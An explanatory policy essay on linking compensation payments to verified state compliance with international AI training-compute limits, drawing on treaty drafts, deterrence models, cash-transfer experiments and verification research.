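# Linking compensation payments to verified compliance with AI training limits

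## Why states might be paid to keep to AI training limits

An AI training limit is an agreed ceiling on the amount of computation that anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence model. During training, computers adjust the model's parameters (its internal numbers) until it performs well. Developers measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A state that accepts a limit gives up the more capable models it could have built and any income or military advantage they would have brought. Other states might therefore pay it to accept, and they might withhold the money until someone has verified that it is complying.

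No government has yet paid another for verified compliance with AI training limits. The idea is based on earlier deals in which states received money or goods for freezing nuclear programmes, phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer or leaving forests standing.

### What a limit would look like

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a proposed treaty, with fifteen articles, for a coalition led by the United States and China. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted it in November 2025. MIRI expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods.

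The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros). A state must report any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP beforehand, open the code and data to review, and wait for inspectors to approve it. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. A lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed when the agreement began. Many of those models can be freely downloaded, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, but it could limit how much people improve them.

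Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. On the same assumptions, 1,600 chips, costing roughly $50 million, would reach the prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP in about a week. A mid-sized state or a large company could easily afford that. This is why the draft also requires every cluster larger than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility, and why someone might want to pay other states as well as the two superpowers.

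Under the ceiling, a state with an AI industry would give up a kind of work its companies already do. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. They limit training operations instead, because a developer can estimate the number in advance. The drawback is that a fixed ceiling allows more capable models as training becomes more efficient. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 9 × 10^24 FLOP today would fit under the ceiling in two years. They would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training and let the coalition's technical staff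 propose lower thresholds. Falling computation requirements also complicate compensation, because the value of what a state gives up will change after the parties have agreed on a price.

There is no consensus on the compute threshold either. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals with thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Some of these thresholds would trigger a ban and others only closer oversight, so they are not strictly comparable.

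As of early December 2026, there is no binding global limit on AI training and no fund to compensate states for accepting one. Calls to slow down are common, however. In September, the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, and its *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) described AI as the top item for the two presidents' coming meeting. Later that month, Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported on a US bill for a permanent ban, and Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed world leaders' calls at the United Nations for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on common capability limits, which would bind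 companies rather than states. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, argued on 2 December that companies' voluntary promises will fail unless they grow into a global agreement.

### What existing proposals offer to states that join

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the main reward for joining the coalition is permission to own, buy and make AI chips under supervision. A state outside the coalition can expect to be refused when it tries to buy them. Scher and colleagues describe this as "a positive incentive to join", and they back it with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes against data centres. The members of the governing council, at first only the United States and China, fund the coalition's budget, but none of the fifteen articles provides for payments to states.

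The commentary mentions compensation in passing, noting that the US government might have to compensate private owners if it took their chips. It also cites the International Science and Technology Center, which has worked since 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs, as a precedent for offering incentives to experts who lose their work. In both cases the money would go to people or firms rather than states.

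*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text from If Anyone Builds It, has the same 10^24 ceiling but a different budget. Every member contributes on a scale derived from the one the United Nations uses, so on paper even a poor state would pay in. Members may also add voluntary sums for research and for building one another's technical capacity.

In a later post, MIRI says more about inducements. It argues that small countries may hesitate to join because monitoring is expensive relative to their economies and they have limited intelligence services. It therefore says wealthier members should share costs and give technical assistance, founders should carry out much of the early monitoring, and all members should have access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work. The post gives no sums or dates.

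*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), modelled loosely on Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", proposes that states regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits, and keep dangerous capabilities away from non-members. Benefit-sharing is meant partly to compensate states for the burden of the other two commitments. That burden is safety regulation, which is much lighter than a hard ceiling on training. Recipients would choose from a menu that includes subsidised access to models, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe warns that a recipient might defect and "still walk away with shared assets" such as chips or the files that make up a trained model. His sanction is expulsion, which would cut the state off from advanced hardware and software. The states that stand to gain most from advanced AI would have to contribute to the benefit-sharing programmes, but he leaves open how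 to make funding for the whole scheme credible and lasting.

The longest discussion of cash is in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) suggest that leading AI states could make benefits conditional on joining safety agreements. A lagging state that believed the promise might do better by cutting its own AI investment and taking its share than by running a risky race. Cash lets the recipient buy whatever it needs most, and it may also be safer than sharing technology. They warn that shared technology could bring a lagging state close enough to the front to make racing worthwhile. Cash only partly avoids this risk, because a state can spend it on chips unless the coalition controls who may buy them.

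Dennis and colleagues consider several sources for the money, including larger foreign aid budgets, a multilateral fund and a pledge by AI companies to give away part of any enormous profits. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much to redistribute or when to begin. They also expect recipients to doubt the promises, which is understandable, since only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the United Nations' target of spending 0.7% of national income on aid in 2023. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) also links redistribution and technology transfer to the control of dangerous capabilities.

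Neither the two treaty drafts, nor MIRI's post, nor O'Keefe, nor Dennis and colleagues specify a payment schedule, in which a fund pays a given sum on a given date if a given body certifies a given fact. One likely reason is that the coalition can cut a cheating member's access to supervised computing the same day. Money already paid is much harder to recover, so a scheme that uses cash needs a separate way to withdraw the benefit. Researchers wrote all of these texts, which show what the field has thought of so far but are poor evidence of what a finance ministry would sign.

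### Joining and complying

A payment can give a state a reason to join an agreement on AI training limits, and a reason not to cheat once it has joined. For the state to join, it must be better off inside the agreement than outside it, which is called the participation condition. For it to keep to the limits after joining, it must be better off complying than secretly violating them, which is called the compliance condition.

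A payment can persuade a state to join without giving it a reason to comply. In an invented example, a state could gain $10 billion a year by openly training above the limit (its resumption value). The payers offer it $12 billion a year for being a member, so it joins and is $2 billion better off. Once inside, it could also run a smaller secret programme worth $6 billion a year. If the payment arrives regardless, the state gains $12 billion a year by complying and $18 billion by cheating. Doubling the payment would raise these totals to $24 billion and $30 billion, but cheating would still be worth an extra $6 billion, so a larger payment for membership does not help to satisfy the compliance condition.

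A payment can help if it is conditional, meaning that the recipient receives or keeps the money only if an inspection body finds compliance. It helps only to the extent that the inspectors are likely to catch a violation.

But a state that fears a mistaken finding of violation, or suspects that the payers will invent one when budgets are tight, will value a conditional $12 billion at less than the full amount. If resuming training is worth $10 billion to the state, a little doubt is enough to make it prefer to stay out. Stricter terms meant to keep a state compliant can therefore discourage it from joining.

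Existing proposals focus mainly on getting states to join. MIRI presents its inducements as ways to attract states that have not joined, and relies mostly on inspectors and the threat of punishment to keep members compliant. Access to computing gives members something to lose if they break the limits, but nobody has worked out whether that would be enough to keep them compliant.

### Who pays, who checks and who holds the money

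Any such arrangement has to fill four roles. The payers are the states, or the fund acting for them, that provide the money. The recipient is the state that is paid for keeping to the training limit. The verifier reports whether the recipient has complied. The holder keeps the money between the promise and the payment, and the choice of holder matters because whoever has the money during a dispute is under less pressure to settle.

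A state that receives payments can also have a say in whether it has complied. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a technical body gathers the evidence, but the governing council decides whether a violation has occurred, and its decisions generally need consensus. If the United States or China ever received payments, it could apparently veto the finding that would stop them.

Four devices tie the money to the finding:

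- A tranche is one instalment of a larger payment, which the payers release when the recipient meets a stated condition.
- Escrow is money that a third party holds and releases to one side or the other when the verifier certifies a stated event.
- Clawback is the recovery of money already paid, after the verifier finds a violation.
- Suspension is a halt to future payments, which the payers can lift when the recipient restores compliance.

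Tranches, suspension, escrow and clawback differ mainly in who holds the money if compliance breaks down. With tranches and suspension, the payers still hold it, and with escrow, a third party does. With clawback, the recipient already has the money, and the payers must find a way to make it pay them back.

All four assume that a recipient with money at risk will behave. But the payers have something at risk too. By offering $12 billion a year, they reveal that the recipient's restraint is worth at least that much to them, and the recipient can ask for $15 billion at each payment date. It can threaten to resume training openly unless the price goes up, and the draft by Scher and colleagues, like most arms control treaties, does allow a member to withdraw, though on stiff terms. Payers could also put pressure on recipients. Dennis and colleagues worry that rich states could use the promise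 of benefits to coerce poor ones, or withdraw the benefits once the recipients had come to depend on them. The test for each device is therefore whether it makes a recipient more likely to keep to the limit or mostly strengthens its bargaining position.

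## When a conditional payment deters a violation

A conditional payment deters a secret violation if the recipient expects to lose at least as much by violating the training limit as it would gain. The expected loss is the probability that the verifier finds the violation, multiplied by the stake, which is what the recipient loses if that happens. With p for the probability, S for the stake and G for the gain, the compliance condition is:

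p × S ≥ G

A state that has lost its payment has no further reason to keep to the limit, so it can train openly and gain whatever that brings. Its yearly loss is therefore the payment minus that gain (the resumption value), and may be far less than the sum in the contract.

Suppose the payers offer a state $10 billion a year, and training openly above the limit would be worth $8 billion a year to that state. The agreement has ten years left. A secret violation would bring the state $15 billion in total, and the verifier has a 50% chance of finding it. These figures are invented and ignore discounting (the lower weight people give to money that comes later). To keep the sums simple, the verifier either finds the violation at the start or never finds it, and makes no false accusations.

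If the state complies, it receives $100 billion over the ten years. If it violates, it gains $15 billion at once, then has a 50% chance of still receiving the $100 billion and a 50% chance of losing the payments and earning $80 billion by training openly. Violating is therefore worth $105 billion on average, $5 billion more than complying. The $100 billion offer fails to deter a violation worth $15 billion because losing the payments would leave the state only $20 billion worse off, which at a 50% chance is an expected loss of $10 billion.

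### Why covering a state's costs is not enough

A payment equal to what the state gives up, $8 billion a year in the example, just satisfies the participation condition but leaves the stake at zero. Even a verifier that found every violation would then deter nothing, because the state could give up the payments, train openly and be no worse off.

If the verifier has a 50% chance of detecting the violation, the payers would have to offer $11 billion a year to deter it, which is $3 billion more than the restraint costs the state. Better inspection could reduce the payment needed. A payment of $10 billion a year is enough if the verifier detects at least three in four violations.

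| Terms offered to the recipient | Stake ($ billion) | Expected loss at 50% detection ($ billion) | Does it deter a gain of $15 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 billion a year, free to resume | 0 | 0 | No |
| $10 billion a year, free to resume | 20 | 10 | No |
| $11 billion a year, free to resume | 30 | 15 | Only just |
| $10 billion a year, unable to resume | 100 | 50 | Yes |

In the last row, the payers and their allies also refuse to sell chips to a violator, and the state cannot train openly without them. It then loses the whole $100 billion, and a 15% chance of detection is enough to deter it. This combination is plausible, since Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would already deny chips to states outside the coalition. But the $100 billion is an upper bound, because a state that has stockpiled chips, or can make or smuggle them, can still resume some training.

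A chip embargo would help even if some chips got through. If it cut the resumption value from $8 billion to $7 billion a year, it would change the stake as much as raising the annual payment from $10 billion to $11 billion, without costing the payers another $10 billion over the decade. For a recipient that buys its chips abroad, export controls may therefore be a cheaper way to deter a violation than a larger payment.

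### The same problem in the workplace

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, worked out this logic for employees when they considered how to keep police officers and other enforcers from taking bribes. Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, gives a simple form of their model. An official earns a wage w, could earn v in another job, and is offered a bribe b. If the official accepts, the employer finds out and dismisses them with probability p. Honesty pays if w − v is at least b × (1 − p) / p. Like the stake, w − v is a gain over the next best alternative.

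The condition above differs from Becker and Stigler's model, in which an official who is caught loses the bribe and is left with only the outside wage. If a recipient likewise had to give up its $15 billion gain whenever the verifier found the violation, violating would be worth $97.5 billion on average against $100 billion for complying, and the original $10 billion a year would deter it. Whether a payment works can therefore depend on what happens to the illegally trained model. A state can copy a model's files and hide them, and its researchers will remember what they learned, so it is safer to assume that the violator keeps its gain. But inspectors who could reliably find and destroy such models would reduce the payment needed to deter a violation.

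Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, asked why wages do not fall until everyone has a job. In their model, firms can only sometimes tell whether a worker is making an effort. A worker who could immediately find an equally good job would lose nothing by being fired, and so would have no reason to work hard. Firms therefore pay more than the going wage. When they all do so, they hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment means that a fired worker may not find another job quickly. Their "no-shirking condition" requires the rate at which the firm detects shirking, times the loss from dismissal, to be at least the cost of effort, which is the same form as the compliance condition. A state that can resume training on the day its payments stop is like a worker who can immediately find an equally good job.

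Shapiro and Stiglitz also found that the necessary wage rises if workers are impatient or are likely to leave the job anyway. Both results matter for a compensation fund. A government that expects to lose the next election may care little about payments in year eight. And if the recipient in the example thinks the fund will collapse after five years even if it complies, it has only $10 billion at stake instead of $20 billion, which is less than the $15 billion it would gain from a violation, even if detection is certain.

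Some evidence suggests that officials behave as these models predict. Olken describes a study of a 1996 corruption crackdown in Buenos Aires. The study measured corruption by the prices that public hospitals paid for identical supplies. Prices fell by about 15% while audits were most intense and stayed about 10% below their old level after the audits eased. Higher pay for procurement officers made no detectable difference before the crackdown or at its height. Hospitals with better-paid officers paid significantly less only in the later phase, when auditing was moderate. This fits the theory, since a good salary is not at risk if nobody checks, and heavy checking may deter corruption even without a good salary. Olken thinks the study probably doesn't settle the question.

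For a training limit, p has to be the probability that a violation stops the money, which may be much lower than the probability of an inspection. In a randomised trial in Indonesia, Olken raised the probability that the government would audit a village road project from 4% to 100%, but the share of spending that went missing fell only from about 28% to 19%. Auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but most were procedural faults, such as missing receipts, which did not prove theft. Project heads in audited villages also hired more of their relatives, which the auditors did not check. States under a training limit may likewise shift their effort to whatever inspectors are not counting, such as research into more efficient training.

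### Do conditions add anything to the money?

The condition may be unnecessary if a state that receives generous payments would cooperate anyway, out of goodwill or because it can now afford to. The best test of this idea comes from households. *Cash or Condition?* (Baird, McIntosh and Özler, 2011) studied a two-year programme involving 2,284 schoolgirls in 161 small areas of Malawi's Zomba district. In 46 areas, girls and their parents received monthly payments only if the girl had attended at least 80% of school days in the previous month. In 27 areas they received payments of the same average value with no conditions, and in 88 areas they received nothing.

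Both kinds of payment reduced dropping out, but the unconditional payments had only 43% of the effect of the conditional ones. The conditional group also scored higher than the unconditional group on an English reading test.

The researchers also randomly varied the payments from $5 to $15 a month for each household. Among families who had to meet the condition, the smallest payment raised enrolment almost as much as the larger ones. We would expect this from the compliance condition once the stake exceeds the gain from violating. When payments were unconditional, larger payments to parents did raise enrolment, but matching the effect of the smallest conditional payment would have taken about $5 more a month.

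Baird and colleagues estimate, without adjusting for differences between the groups, that the condition kept only about 8% of the girls in school. They estimate that about 61% would have stayed with unconditional money, many of them with no money at all, and that 31% would have dropped out under either scheme. A fund for AI restraint would probably face a similar mixture of states that would comply anyway, states that no affordable payment would persuade, and some whose compliance would depend on the payment.

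The ranking of the two schemes also depended on who reported the results. By the girls' own account, unconditional payments added 0.41 school terms and conditional payments added 0.23. When the researchers asked the teachers, conditional payments did better, so payers who relied on the girls' own reports would have chosen the wrong scheme. Attendance records showed that 17% of the girls in the unpaid group who said they were enrolled in a given term had never attended that term, and the girls with unconditional payments exaggerated just as often.

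Conditions also had a drawback. By the end of the programme, girls in the unconditional group were 44% less likely to have married and 27% less likely to have been pregnant than girls who received nothing. The conditional payments had no detectable effect on marriage or pregnancy, because they stopped when a girl left school, which is when she was most at risk. Similarly, payers who cut off a state for violating a training limit could lose other benefits of the payments, such as access for inspectors.

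A follow-up study, *When the Money Runs Out* (Baird, McIntosh and Özler, 2019), found that the beneficial effects of the unconditional payments on marriage, pregnancy and HIV infection disappeared soon after the payments ended. Conditional payments had lasting effects on education and fertility only for girls who had been out of school at the start. If states are at all similar, a fund should expect restraint to last not much longer than its payments.

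The closest experimental parallel to paying for restraint is a trial in Uganda, reported in *Cash for carbon* (Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues, 2017). The trial offered forest owners in 60 villages 70,000 Ugandan shillings per hectare each year for two years if they conserved their forest, and made no offer in 61 other villages. Satellite images showed that tree cover fell by 4.2% in the villages offered payments and by 9.1% in the others. The researchers found no sign that owners had cut down trees on nearby land instead.

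The payments therefore prevented about half of the loss, but the trial had no group that received unconditional money, so it cannot separate the effect of the condition from the effect of the cash. Payers may also pay for a lot of restraint that would have happened anyway, since about nine-tenths of the tree cover survived in the villages without payments.

These experiments support a modest claim about AI. When the temptation to violate is small and someone checks reliably, a payment achieves more for the same money if it is conditional. But a schoolgirl in Zomba could not hide a year's absence from her teacher or hold out for a higher payment, and a Ugandan farmer could not gain power over the people paying him by cutting down trees. A government might hope to hide its AI training, hold out for more money, and use the AI to gain power over those paying it. There are models of that case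 but no experiments.

### A model of a pause between rivals

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Texas A&M University economist Gan analyses a pause in AI development between two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Each can comply or secretly advance. If an inspection detects the advance in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the two race. Gan derives each country's payoffs from the value of surviving, the value of controlling the technology, the costs of development and the risk of catastrophe. That risk is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race.

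With Gan's baseline numbers, a country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it breaks out and is not detected in time, and 1.0 if it is detected in time and a race follows. At a detection probability of about 32%, breaking out is worth 2.5 on average, the same as complying, so any higher probability deters it. The threshold is this low because a country loses 1.5 relative to complying if its breakout fails, but gains only 0.7 if it succeeds. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, so 32% is not an estimate for any real pair of countries.

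Gan's game contains no payments between states. Suppose we add an outside fund that gives a country a transfer worth 1.0, which the country loses if an inspection finds a breakout. (This extension and the figures derived from it are not Gan's.) Complying is now worth 3.5, an undetected breakout 4.2, and a race still 1.0. The detection probability needed to deter a breakout falls from about 32% to about 22%. If the fund pays the same transfer in every outcome, including a race, all the payoffs rise by 1.0 and the required probability stays at about 32%.

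| Outcome for the country | No transfer | Transfer of 1.0, lost on detection | Transfer of 1.0 in every outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries comply | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Breakout that nobody finds in time | 3.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Breakout found, then a race | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Detection probability needed to deter | 32% | 22% | 32% |

Larger transfers help less and less. Doubling the transfer to 2.0 lowers the detection probability needed for deterrence to 17%. To lower it to 10%, the fund would have to pay 4.8, almost twice what the agreement is worth to a country that complies. Using the payment to justify inspecting less is also risky, because a country that breaks out anyway is then more likely to succeed. Its chance of success is 68% at 32% detection and 78% at 22%.

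Who pays also affects deterrence. If the leader paid the transfer to the follower, complying would be worth only 1.5 to the leader, and an undetected breakout 2.2. Deterring the leader would then require a 58% chance of detection instead of 32%. A transfer between the two rivals would make the follower more reliable and the leader less so, which is a good reason for the money to come from third parties.

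Most of the deterrence in this game comes from the rival's threat to restart. Without that threat, a violator would gain 0.7 and, if caught, lose only its transfer of 1.0, so deterring it would require a 70% chance of detection. Small recipients may be closer to this case, since the United States is unlikely to abandon a global pause because a minor power has trained one illegal model. For them, nearly all the deterrence would have to come from the risk of losing the payment and access to chips.

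Gan considers another way to make complying more attractive, in which both countries do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors verify it. In Gan's illustration, this lowers the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8% and raises the value of complying from 2.5 to 2.6. By the same arithmetic as before, the probability of detection needed to deter a violation falls to about 27%. The shared research therefore has half the effect of the cash transfer for about a tenth of the value. A country that breaks out loses the extra safety immediately, even if nobody notices, but keeps collecting cash until an inspection detects the violation. Payers should probably offer benefits of this kind, where they can, before they offer money.

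Violations become harder to deter the longer a pause lasts. Both countries keep acquiring computing power even while they comply, so a secret programme that starts later can catch up faster. In Gan's calibration, the follower would need 12 months to catch the leader if it started at the beginning of the pause, but only 8.6 months if it started after one year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors then have less time to find a breakout while it still matters, so deterrence needs more intensive monitoring. After 18.9 months, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either country. By the same formulas, the transfer of 1.0 to the follower, lost on detection, could delay this point by about a year, to roughly month 30, provided that an outside fund paid for it.

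### When the prize is power

The most serious objection is that some governments may believe that the first country to build a sufficiently capable AI will dominate the others, and will compare the payment with that prize. Suppose that the state in the first example values a successful breakout at $500 billion instead of $15 billion. With even odds of detection, the payers would have to offer $108 billion a year to deter it. Cutting off its chips would reduce the required payment only to $100 billion.

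Gan's formulas lead to a similar result. If control of the technology is worth ten times as much as in the baseline, the detection probability needed to deter a breakout rises from 32% to 66%, and a conditional transfer of 1.0 lowers it only to 63%. The payment is then too small to matter, and the remaining deterrent is the chance of failing and ending up in a dangerous race.

Even monitoring may not deter a violation between countries with equal capabilities. Gan points out that if two countries have paused at the same level, a secret advance immediately puts one of them ahead. If being ahead is decisive, inspectors have no time to find the violation, and no finite amount of monitoring deters it. In the compliance condition, p is then zero, so the size of the stake does not matter. A country that had won decisive power would also hardly miss the payments, and might be able to take the money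 by force.

But a breakout will not be decisive for every state that attempts one. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader's frozen position if the leader waits out the full 36-month pause. The leader still reaches AI that surpasses top human experts first, in month 39.6, because the follower's research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. The follower's temporary lead is decisive only if it can use it before the leader catches up. For a country with less computing power, or one further behind, a decisive breakout is even less realistic.

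Conditional payments are therefore a poor tool for restraining the United States or China. They also look weak against a close follower with plenty of computing power. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring to deter.

Payments are most likely to deter states that can afford a prohibited training run but could not hope to win an AI race. There may be quite a few of them, since such a run is cheap relative to a national budget. They would mostly gain commercial income, prestige or an advantage over a neighbour from a violation. Payers can outbid gains of that size, especially if the state depends on imported chips. States with no chips and no plans for such a run would keep to the limit without payment, much as most of the trees in Uganda would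 have been left standing anyway. Paying these states prevents few violations, but it may still be worthwhile if it persuades them to admit inspectors.

Payers cannot see how much a government expects to gain from breaking the limits. A government that expects AI to give it decisive power has a strong incentive to sign the agreement, because it can collect $10 billion a year while it prepares to break out. The payment would then subsidize those preparations, and the payers would find out only through the verifier.

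## What counts as verified compliance

A contract that pays a state for keeping to a training limit must define its trigger, the finding that releases the money. It must specify what the verifier measures, over what period, how sure the verifier must be, and who rules on the recipient's objections. In a hypothetical contract, the payers release $2.5 billion for each quarter in which the verifier certifies that the recipient declared its large chip clusters, that nobody used them for a prohibited run, and that inspectors got into every suspected site on time. An independent panel rules on disputes within 60 days.

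A quarterly certificate would fit the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, under which states update their registers of chip clusters at least every 90 days. But the training limit applies to the total compute used to train a model, so the verifier has to keep a running total for each model across quarters. For example, a developer could use 6 × 10^23 FLOP on one model in March and the same again in April, breaking the 10^24 ceiling without exceeding it in either quarter.

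### Who gets the money when the evidence is unclear

Payers can pay unless the verifier finds a violation, or pay only if the recipient shows that it complied. The two rules give the same result when the evidence is clear. When it is unclear, payers still pay under the first rule, so the recipient gains by hiding information from inspectors. Under the second rule, payers withhold the money, which gives the recipient a reason to let inspectors in but also gives payers who are short of money a reason to remain unconvinced.

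The choice between paying until a violation is found and paying only after compliance is certified matters more when the deciding body acts by consensus, as the draft treaty's council does. One member friendly to the recipient could block a finding of violation and keep the payments going, while one hostile member, possibly a payer, could block certification and stop them.

A report that no violation was found is also weak evidence of compliance unless the inspectors were likely to find one. Suppose the payers think there is a 10% chance that a state is running a secret programme. If the inspectors would detect half of such programmes and they find nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. If they would detect only one in ten, it falls only to 9%.

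### What a verifier could certify

| Claim | Main evidence | What the verifier could certify |
|---|---|---|
| The declared chips are where the state says they are | Registers, serial numbers, cameras, inspectors' counts | That the claim is true |
| Nobody used a monitored facility for prohibited training | Power and network measurements, activity logs, repeat runs of declared work | That the claim is true, if the logs account for nearly all the chips' time |
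| An approved training run stayed under the limit | Code, data, saved copies of the model | That the claim is true |
| There are no hidden sites | Satellite images, electricity records, chip sales, whistleblowers | That a search of a stated quality found nothing |

Counting declared chips is the easiest of these tasks, and showing what the chips did is harder. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a form of bookkeeping for this. A data centre logs what its chips do, and a verifier re-runs some of the declared work to test the log. The operator then shows that the chip-hours left unexplained are too few for a violation.

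With a ceiling as low as 10^24 FLOP, a facility's records must account for almost all of its chip time. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach that ceiling, or about 11,700 chip-days. A facility with 10,000 H100s has 900,000 chip-days in a quarter, so a prohibited run would fit into 1.3% of them, or 0.13% at a facility with 100,000 H100s.

Verifiers could rely less on bookkeeping if the chips were physically unsuited to large training runs. Scher and Thiergart think a promising method is to limit the data flowing in and out of small groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could still run a model that answers users' questions but could not be efficiently combined with other groups for a training run. A simpler option is to switch the chips off, which the draft treaty requires wherever the verifier cannot otherwise rule out prohibited use. Inspectors or other approved methods would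 then confirm that the chips stay off.

Researchers disagree about how soon compliance could be verified. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart also expect most of their methods to need years of development, though they think physical access can often substitute for missing technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic, arguing that inspectors working alongside staff could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved run. Much of the disagreement comes from how much intrusion each expects states to accept. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use the same kinds of data centres and insist on secrecy. A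 fund might start sooner with recipients that have few such secrets and are willing to let inspectors in.

### Hidden sites

Inspectors cannot visit sites they don't know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts (MW), enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s, but that detection weakens as facilities get smaller. In one test, a satellite image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four below it.

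Cooling equipment is the main clue. A building with 10,000 H100s needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, which look odd on a building that size. One with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit inside a 12-metre container.

Small facilities can break the limit. By the same arithmetic, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, 1,000 would take 12 days and 100 would take about four months. A site with 1,000 chips, a tenth of the number that satellites can reliably spot, could therefore complete about 30 prohibited runs a year.

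Payers could instead try to account for all the chips. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. Most of those may be in ordinary use at small firms, but a million chips could supply 1,000 sites with 1,000 chips each. Knowing who owns a chip also does not always reveal its location.

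These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide a facility. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. But their 10 MW figure depends on a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, find the seabed a less likely hiding place for a data centre than an underground or disguised site, mainly because large training runs need constant repairs. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. But Teague and colleagues were considering a cluster of 100,000 H100s. At Meta's failure rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would have only five or six interruptions, so a low training limit makes the seabed more practical than their conclusion suggests. Investigators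 would then depend more on spotting the construction work, which needs specialised shipyards and cable-laying vessels.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than searching for secret data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes to a monitored facility, the verifier has to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. That search is easier for recipients that import their chips and never had many, because sales records can show roughly how many to look for. For other recipients, nobody could know enough to certify that no hidden sites exist.

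Payment could depend on conduct that a verifier can observe, such as meeting deadlines. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a state must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's call and answer another member's concerns within five days. A state with a well-hidden site could still meet both deadlines, but a state that kept inspectors out for longer than 24 hours would lose the money, and no one would have to prove what was inside.

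The parties would still have to agree on how good the search must be, which science alone cannot determine. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. The talks failed, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspectors. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to treat every imaginable evasion as proof that verification is impossible.

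Compensation makes this problem worse because payers can save money by raising the standard of proof after signing. A numerical standard would be harder to change. For instance, the agreement could require the search to have at least a 50% chance of finding a 1,000-chip site within a year. The verifier could test its search against this standard by having a volunteer state hide a cluster of that size.

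### The cost of false alarms

A verifier will also sometimes accuse a state that has complied. If it does so in 2% of quarters, a compliant state has about a 55% chance (1 − 0.98^40) of having its payments wrongly stopped at least once in ten years.

The damage depends on what follows a finding. The state in the earlier example receives $10 billion a year and could earn $8 billion a year by training openly. If the first finding ended the payments for good, the state would collect an average of 27 of the 40 quarterly payments. Its advantage over training openly from the start would fall from $20 billion to $13.6 billion over the decade. That is less than the $15 billion it could gain from a secret violation, so even a verifier that caught every violation could not deter one.

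Most findings of a violation might be wrong. If 1% of recipients violated the limits in a given quarter, and the verifier caught half of them but wrongly flagged about 2% of compliant recipients, about four in five of its findings would be against compliant states. This is a strong argument against letting a single finding end the payments.

One remedy is a second inspection. If the two inspections made mistakes independently, the chance of two false findings in the same quarter would be 0.04%, and the ten-year risk would fall from 55% to 1.6%. However, an odd-looking building could mislead both teams, so their mistakes would not be independent. If the second inspection repeated half of the false findings, the ten-year risk would still be 33%.

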